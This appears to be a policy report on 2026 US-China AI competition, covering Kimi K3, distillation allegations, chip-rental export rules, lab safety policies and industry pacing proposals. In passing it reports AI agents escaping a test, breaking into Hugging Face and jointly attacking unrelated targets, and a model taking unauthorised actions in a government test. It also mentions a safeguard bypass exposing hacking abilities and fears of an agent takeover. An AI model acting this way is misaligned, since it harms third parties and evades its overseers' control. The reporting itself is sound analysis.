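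The argument can be written as an inequality. Suppose a country has a probability *p* of winning the race, winning is worth *W*, losing costs *L*, and cooperation is worth *C*. Racing is better only if *pW* − (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *C*. As *p* falls towards one half, the left side shrinks, and a risk-averse country will want a larger margin before it races. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory for frontier AI, open enough for each side to trust that the other does not have better AI.

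One objection is that an AI lead might compound, since better AI could speed up the development of the next model and make each step ahead worth more than the last. Goldstein and Salib accept that this would favour racing for a country already well ahead. But they argue that two nearly tied countries gain the least from each extra investment, and that each country can cancel out the other's investment.

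Their conclusion depends on how close the two countries are, which they admit was unclear in March 2025. CAISI's estimate suggests that the United States was still ahead by about eight months, but nobody knows how much a lead of that size matters. If AI progress is about to speed up sharply, that lead could be decisive, and American officials would have a reason to refuse a deal. If progress stays gradual, the lead offers little protection from a Chinese laboratory that can follow within a year, and the case for cooperation is much stronger.

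## Kimi K3 and the response in 2026

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that the United States led DeepSeek by about eight months. On July 16, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, and to many people in Washington the American lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks. Within six days, the White House accused Moonshot of copying an American model. Four months later, after a scandal at Nvidia, it took its strongest measure, restricting the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

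### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the trained numbers that determine how a model responds, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion. K3 uses only a small part of its parameters at any moment. Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 sub-networks called experts, of which 16 work on each token (a word or piece of a word). K3 accepts text and images, up to a million tokens at a time.

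Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, while Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model on general sale, cost $50. But Gordon (2026) pointed out in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* that K3 was expensive for a Chinese model. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), cost $4.40, and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87. Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights on July 27, so for the first eleven days nobody outside the company could run or inspect the model independently.

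Moonshot said that K3 performed competitively with Fable 5 and substantially better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Early rankings supported the first claim better than the second. Arena, which compares models in blind tests, found that developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). K3 only tied with Sol on Arena's general text ranking. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and Sol, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

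Gordon reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, about half a year after K3 arrived. Shortly before K3's release, the US government had restricted American companies' models. In June it abruptly withdrew Fable and a stronger model, Mythos, from the market after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed the hacking abilities of Mythos, on which Fable is based. Officials also told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first. Fable had been back on sale for 15 days when Moonshot released K3.

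### What the tests found

CAISI took more than eight months to publish its tests of DeepSeek R1, but it published results for K3 in one week, before the weights were due. It worked with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, the ability that had led the US government to withdraw Fable and Mythos.

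In the first test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved it, while the strongest models achieved it for 20 flaws on average. K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking.

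The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models did so in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result shows only that K3 can attack small, poorly protected systems. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying in either test. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show what an ordinary customer could do with them.

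The results were preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from the Chrome test alone because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the testers could run. Still, the gaps are large, and they weaken the idea that K3 had made the June restrictions pointless. Those restrictions concerned hacking, where K3 was much further behind than in writing websites.

By mid-September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's list, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. The drop shows how quickly the American companies moved, but it doesn't measure their lead in months. On November 27 Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. That is a forecast of the effect of American restrictions, not a test result, though it is close to CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek in May. Chow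 (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported talk in July of a lead of weeks, which was probably an overreaction to the launch.

### The accusation that was already waiting

American companies had accused Moonshot of distillation before K3 existed. The Next Web reported in April that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

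On April 23 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, sent US government departments a memo saying that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memo said the government would share information with AI companies, work with them on defences, help them coordinate, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It imposed no penalty. The State Department then told its diplomats to warn other governments about Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

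A day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify companies that carry out such campaigns and would create a public list of them. The president could then freeze their assets but would not have to.

The companies could exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but they shared little because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The nuclear suppliers' governments could tell each other about suspicious buyers without that worry.

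When K3 appeared, the White House already had an explanation for Chinese progress and a short list of suspects.

| Date | Step | Time from K3's release | K3's part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 23, 2026 | White House memo on distillation | 12 weeks before | None |
| July 17 | David Sacks, a White House adviser, cites K3 against AI regulation | 1 day | Caused it |
| July 22 | Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable | 6 days | Caused it |
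| July 23 | US and UK publish hacking tests | 7 days | Caused it |
| August 4 | White House exempts open-weight models from its testing framework | 19 days | Prompted the debate |
| November 19 | Rule on rented computing power takes effect | 18 weeks | An argument |

### Threats and denials

On July 22 Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model" (Acharya and Chiacu 2026, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for the purpose, which switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). He also alleged that Moonshot had used servers with advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand to get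 around export controls (Park 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*).

The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions that week and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. But the administration did not want to attack open-weight models in general. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials treated small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal way to make cheaper models, but called it theft when a company did it on an industrial scale with fake accounts, or by breaking the terms of service.

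Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's design, not from distillation. China's government first responded directly in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and legal basis, and promised to take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and asked for more dialogue on AI between the two governments.

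The complaint about American companies has some basis. Thinking Machines, a start-up, used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the training data for its own model, which it released the day before K3. Cursor, which makes coding tools, also used Kimi to help build its coding agent. But both companies used a model that Moonshot had published for others to run, whereas Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly taking answers from a private model.

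### Did Moonshot distil Fable?

Distillation can explain only part of a model like K3. Developers first pretrain a model on huge amounts of data, which gives it its basic abilities and takes most of the computing power. They then refine how it handles particular tasks in post-training. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the American broadcaster VOA that data from other models matters most at this later stage. Even if Kratsios was right, Moonshot had to pretrain a very large model.

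The timing also suggests that Fable had a limited influence on K3. If Moonshot collected Fable's answers only after the model went back on sale, it had 15 days to gather them, train on them and prepare the launch. That would have been enough for a late round of post-training, but hardly for anything larger. Moonshot may also have collected answers before the June withdrawal, but even with that extra time, Fable probably influenced the last stages of K3's training at most.

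Some evidence supports the accusation. Kratsios gave specific details of the method but did not publish the information behind them. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported disrupting attempts to extract their models' outputs. Anthropic attributed some of these attempts to Moonshot and Zhipu, and OpenAI linked part of the activity it found to people associated with Moonshot. Both companies compete with Moonshot and benefit if people believe it copied them, but repeated accusations from separate companies are hard to dismiss.

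K3's poor hacking results could be another sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain them, and Kratsios's April memo said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. Fable's safeguards are meant to keep customers from using its hacking abilities, so a model trained on its answers would have seen few examples of hacking. This is weak evidence, though, because a company that was short of computing power and concentrated on website coding might get the same results without distillation.

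OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who had reason to support the White House, said in the week of the accusation that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how much distillation contributes to any particular company's models.

Moonshot therefore probably did train on American models' answers to some extent, but nobody has shown publicly how much K3 gained from it. The size of that gain affects the remedy, as it did with Soviet submarines in 1987. If K3 owed most of its strength to Fable, Anthropic could slow Moonshot by detecting fake accounts; otherwise, the chips used for pretraining matter much more.

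### Arguments for doing less

David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, used K3 to argue against regulating American developers. He complained that the country was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He wrote that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests.

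Sacks was right that an American approval process could not have stopped Moonshot from releasing K3. But the process would have applied to American models, which the government's tests found far more dangerous than K3 in the hands of a hacker. The release of a foreign model that is weaker at hacking is a poor reason to stop checking the stronger ones. Sacks has a better argument about delay, since rules that hold American companies back by months would matter more if Chinese companies really were only weeks behind.

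Nvidia argued against restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, it and 24 other companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, published a letter supporting open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Nearly 200 American start-ups also urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese models, according to China's commerce ministry. On July 28, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied members of Congress and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. On August 4, the White House exempted open-weight models from its new testing framework.

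ZeroHedge's *The Last Man Defending ‘Open’ AI Just Left The Building* (2026), a partisan commentary in favour of open models, credits the exemption to Huang. He may have helped, but Kratsios had already defended open-weight models two days before the letter, in the statement in which he accused Moonshot. Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to run open-weight models themselves. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that American AI companies lobbied against open weights because they saw them as a competitive threat.

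### The November rule on rented computing power

Since October 2023, American rules had barred the export of advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. The rules did not expressly mention renting, so it seemed that Chinese companies could rent time on the same chips in another country. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew quickly to serve them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes those four countries as regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

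The Commerce Department closed this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says that computing power of this kind could help train models for weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. Its main parts are as follows:

- **Rented computing power.** An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.
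- **Later changes.** If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence too.
- **Five more countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Chips for American companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports.
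- **An exemption.** The limit on rentals does not cover the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products or posts.

The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation a set of chips can do. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore still rent from one data centre a little over a third of the processing power DeepSeek used for V3's final training run. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators must add up the computing power of linked sites, so they cannot split one customer's work among connected data centres to stay under the limit. The text does not specify what happens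 if a customer rents from unconnected companies, although slow links would make it hard to train one model that way.

Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to American chips. Shipments already on their way on November 19 may finish under the old rules by December 21 (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). The department is taking public comments until January 19 and decides on each licence separately.

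The November rule covers a company based on where it is headquartered, regardless of its conduct. Zhipu, which signed the Seoul safety commitments in 2024, faces the same licence requirement as Moonshot, which did not. A country could qualify for nuclear imports by accepting full-scope safeguards, but the rule has no equivalent safety condition for Chinese AI companies to meet.

The rule may also be open to challenge in court. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. The department now holds that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, which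 gives companies that relied on the earlier advice a good reason to object.

### Whether K3 set off the rule

The rule came out four months after K3 and four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12. He left over a relationship with Alice Huang, an unrelated former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Some American media called her a suspected Chinese spy. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* notes that AFP could not verify this claim, and China's foreign ministry rejected it. Megaspeed had reportedly bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and put many of them in data centres that allegedly served Chinese customers.

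Officials had known about the problem for much longer. Commerce Department investigators began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 six months before K3. The Senate did not act on it until the day Huang resigned, when negotiators agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, according to the commentator alimcforever's *Nvidia, China and the Weaponisation of “National Security”* (2026).

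The obstacle was a disagreement inside the administration. Lutnick had resisted tighter controls, while Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted them. Sinocism's *Trump reinstates Jensen Huang; More measures to stabilize PRC stock market* says that the scandal made the dispute public and that the supporters of tighter controls won. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

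The rule is 132 pages long, according to National Law Review, so officials must have drafted most of it before Huang resigned. K3 may well have been one of their reasons for writing it, since Kratsios had complained in July about Moonshot's use of servers in Thailand. But K3 had not led officials to issue the rule in the four months before the scandal. The scandal probably determined when the rule came out, and perhaps whether it came out at all.

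That origin makes it uncertain whether the rule will last. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, eleven days after he resigned, following a sharp fall in technology shares and advice from senior officials. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, told the podcast host Jordan Schneider, in *Jensen Returns*, that the government might have promised Nvidia future export licences in return, though he did not know. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List at about the same time. Sinocism's commentary asks whether Trump will rescind the rule or ignore it, and notes that China could threaten supplies of rare earths to encourage him. For now Commerce is applying the rule, and it published guidance for data centres on December 1.

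### Early effects in China

Evidence of the first effects on Chinese companies consists mostly of forecasts. Reuters reported on November 26 that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was behind its planned November release, and one source said the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week by then, so it cannot be the main reason the model was already late. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to computing power abroad. That is the worst case, because some data centres may get licences.

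Some companies are more exposed than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. The founder of one Chinese education company said that businesses that only build applications on existing models have noticed little effect. Developers were more pessimistic. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the combination of the chip rule and American companies' measures against distillation as a short-term "total lockdown".

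Both Chen and the American analysts expect the rule to speed up the move to Chinese chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next main models on them. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next models on chips of its own design. Chinese companies had already used domestic chips to run finished models, but most preferred Nvidia's for training, which is more demanding. Triolo called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can reliably sustain a long training run.

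Chan expects the American lead to grow at first, while China's AI industry becomes less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If that is right, the rule gives the United States a temporary advantage but reduces its leverage. Similarly, the loss of foreign help after 1974 slowed India's nuclear programme but did not end it.

### China's draft export controls

China also moved to restrict exports of its own technology. On October 16, 2026, a month before the American rule, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including those for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to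 export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for further open-source exports. A model such as K3 would remain available to anyone abroad who had downloaded it. However, the proposal would give the government a legal way to delay or refuse the release of later models. Exporters must already register sales of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

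## AI companies' promises that depend on what rivals do

After Kimi K3, American officials tried to slow Chinese developers. The leading American developers have promised to restrain themselves, though some of these promises depend on what their competitors do. Each company makes its promises in a safety policy, which lists dangerous capabilities a model might have and the safeguards the company will add if a model has them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later counted twelve companies with one.

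Safeguards take time and money, so a company that adds them can fall behind one that does not. Competitor clauses are meant to limit that disadvantage.

### How the safety policies treat rivals

OpenAI has the most explicit competitor clause, which it added in April 2025 when it revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Under *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject safety recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Fortune (2025)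 reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

These conditions resemble the escalator clause of the 1936 naval treaty, but the naval powers had to consult one another, while OpenAI answers only to its own board. An outsider would probably meet the trigger condition just by publishing the weights of a high-risk model, since users can retrain an open-weight model to weaken its safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1*, published in April 2026, states more vaguely that some of the company's safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". *Frontier Safety Framework 3*, published in September 2025, contained the same passage. The passage does not name an event that would release Google from its promises or explicitly permit the company to relax them, but Google could use it to argue for doing so. According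 to the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited external accountability. Google could probably relax its promises on these grounds without outsiders noticing.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following the stricter recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant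 developers are following them too.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes how many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever meant to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

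| Company | Date of the current approach | What rivals do | What the company may then do | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Loosen its own requirements | OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind | By September 2025 | No specific trigger | No explicit permission to relax | Google DeepMind |
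| Anthropic | February 2026 | Other relevant developers follow the industry-wide recommendations | Take on the stricter recommendations | Anthropic |

OpenAI begins with its full requirements and may loosen them because of a single rival, whereas Anthropic begins with less and adds more if other companies do the same. A single company that refuses could therefore keep Anthropic's stricter commitments from ever applying. A capable outsider weakens both policies, though more visibly at OpenAI, which would have to announce the change. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them.

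Anthropic also recommends that developers secure the most dangerous models against theft by the most capable plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats. The cost of security would therefore depend on how capable the outsiders are.

No company is known to have cited a rival's model as a reason to relax a safeguard. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". OpenAI does not seem to have announced any adjustment, even after K3. But Anthropic considerably relaxed its policy when it rewrote it in February, and it justified the change by what rivals might do, though none had yet done it.

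Meta also has a safety framework, which it updated as American and European legal deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, judged that the frameworks of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have "weak teeth". The frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. Without these, a company hardly needs a competitor clause, because it can respond to a rival by interpreting its rules more loosely.

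### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow the automation of AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, companies want neutral rules that bind all of them at once, because a company that slowed alone could lose its place to a less cautious rival.

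The signers included Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count from the first evening, with 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of the staff each company had on LinkedIn. Almost nobody from xAI signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). The letter's modest request made it easier to sign, but Nate Soares, who heads an institute that wants AI development to stop, thought the wording badly understated the danger.

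The two companies then slowed down, briefly and separately. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic reported at the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by its Mythos 5 model during a British government test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Neither company waited for its rivals to pause, but each was dealing with its own failure, and neither pause lasted long enough to test whether the company would accept falling behind.

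### Amodei's essay and the replies

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the Hugging Face agents had worked together to attack targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

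Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments.
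3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step has a limit. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, quotes Amodei's statement that American companies' lead over China determines how far democracies can slow down, and that if they slow by more than that lead allows, unrestrained Chinese projects will pull ahead. Amodei therefore wanted tighter controls on chips and distillation to make the lead as large as possible.

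*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind announced their support the same day. Altman also agreed to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported less than Amodei had asked for. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk expects research to continue at its usual speed while companies hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would reduce misuse, but not the danger from a company's internal models, which had caused the Hugging Face incident.

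Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already spoken against slowing down two days earlier. President Trump also refused, calling fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that he argued the United States could not risk its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese response was equally negative. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. Amodei had given some grounds for this criticism by asking for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay.

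The US and Chinese governments each accepted some measures. Later in September, the White House Accord included steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Why antitrust law matters

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint limit on the speed of AI development could look like such an agreement. According to Miller (2026), Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let rival companies discuss a joint limit.

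*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel, a charge that developing countries once made against the nuclear suppliers. Large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork, but start-ups and developers of open models may not be able to, so rules written by the leaders could protect them from competition. The article also questions whether the evaluators are independent, since Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture to do the work for $1 billion over five years. The objection is a good reason for the government to set the limits and exempt small developers. It is weaker evidence that the limits are unnecessary, since a rule can help the companies that propose it and still reduce risk.

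A law would also remove much of the antitrust problem, because companies obeying a common rule do not have to agree on one among themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines legislation that would require risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

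### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

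Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China, but it could be half or all of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. A company that delays alone therefore mainly risks losing ground to other American companies, most of which say they favour pacing. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% that day, although one day's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a delay.

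The decision went further than Anthropic's policy required, since the policy did not oblige it to wait while rivals kept training. But outsiders have little means of checking how much the delay slowed the company. One reader of StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and was turning to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that Anthropic would not risk its reputation on a fake pause for so small a gain, which is a fair but limited argument. Embedded evaluators could answer the question, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

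### How long a lead lasts

Amodei's claim that the lead limits how far the members can slow down can be put as a simple calculation. Suppose the members' best models are *L* months ahead of the outsider's. The members slow to a share *s* of their normal pace, and the outsider continues at the normal pace. Each month the outsider makes one month's progress and the members make *s* months' progress, so the lead shrinks by 1 − *s*. It runs out after

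*L* / (1 − *s*) months.

If the members have a six-month lead and slow to half pace, the outsider catches up after 12 months. The members make six months' progress in that time, so they gain six extra months for safety work. If they stopped completely, the outsider would catch up after six months, and the members would still gain six months. The time gained always equals the lead, and the pace determines only how quickly the members use it up.

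The result depends heavily on the lead, *L*. Suppose the members plan for 12 months at half pace, but the outsider then releases a model showing that the lead was only three months when they began. The outsider will catch up six months into the slowdown. If the release comes three months in, the members have a lead of one and a half months left, instead of the four and a half they expected. If the lead were only one month at the start, close to what some feared after K3, the members could stay at half pace for only two months.

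The outsider's pace may also depend on the members. Suppose a share *f* of its progress comes from copying them, and that this part slows when they do. The outsider then moves at (1 − *f*) + *fs* of its normal pace. Subtracting the members' pace, *s*, leaves (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*), so the lead lasts

*L* / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)) months.

The table shows how many months the members could stay ahead at half pace.

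| Lead at the start | No copying (*f* = 0) | A quarter of progress copied (*f* = 0.25) | Half of progress copied (*f* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 months | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| 9 months | 18 | 24 | 36 |

The formulas assume that all the members slow equally, that nobody cheats, and that both sides would otherwise advance at the same speed. They treat AI capability as a single scale, although an outsider may be close behind in coding and far behind in hacking. They also assume that losing material to copy affects the outsider immediately, but it can go on learning for some time from models the members have already released.

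The weakest assumption is that a month of progress is worth the same to both sides. If AI is speeding up AI research, members who slow down lose some of that speedup, while an outsider that reaches the same stage gains it. The outsider could then close the last few months of the gap much faster than the formula predicts.

### How much Chinese progress depends on copying

The best evidence on *f* comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains the institute's calculation, which starts from the estimate that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, that alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, the institute estimated that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those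 months by distilling American models. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months is close to the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, according to the research group Epoch AI.

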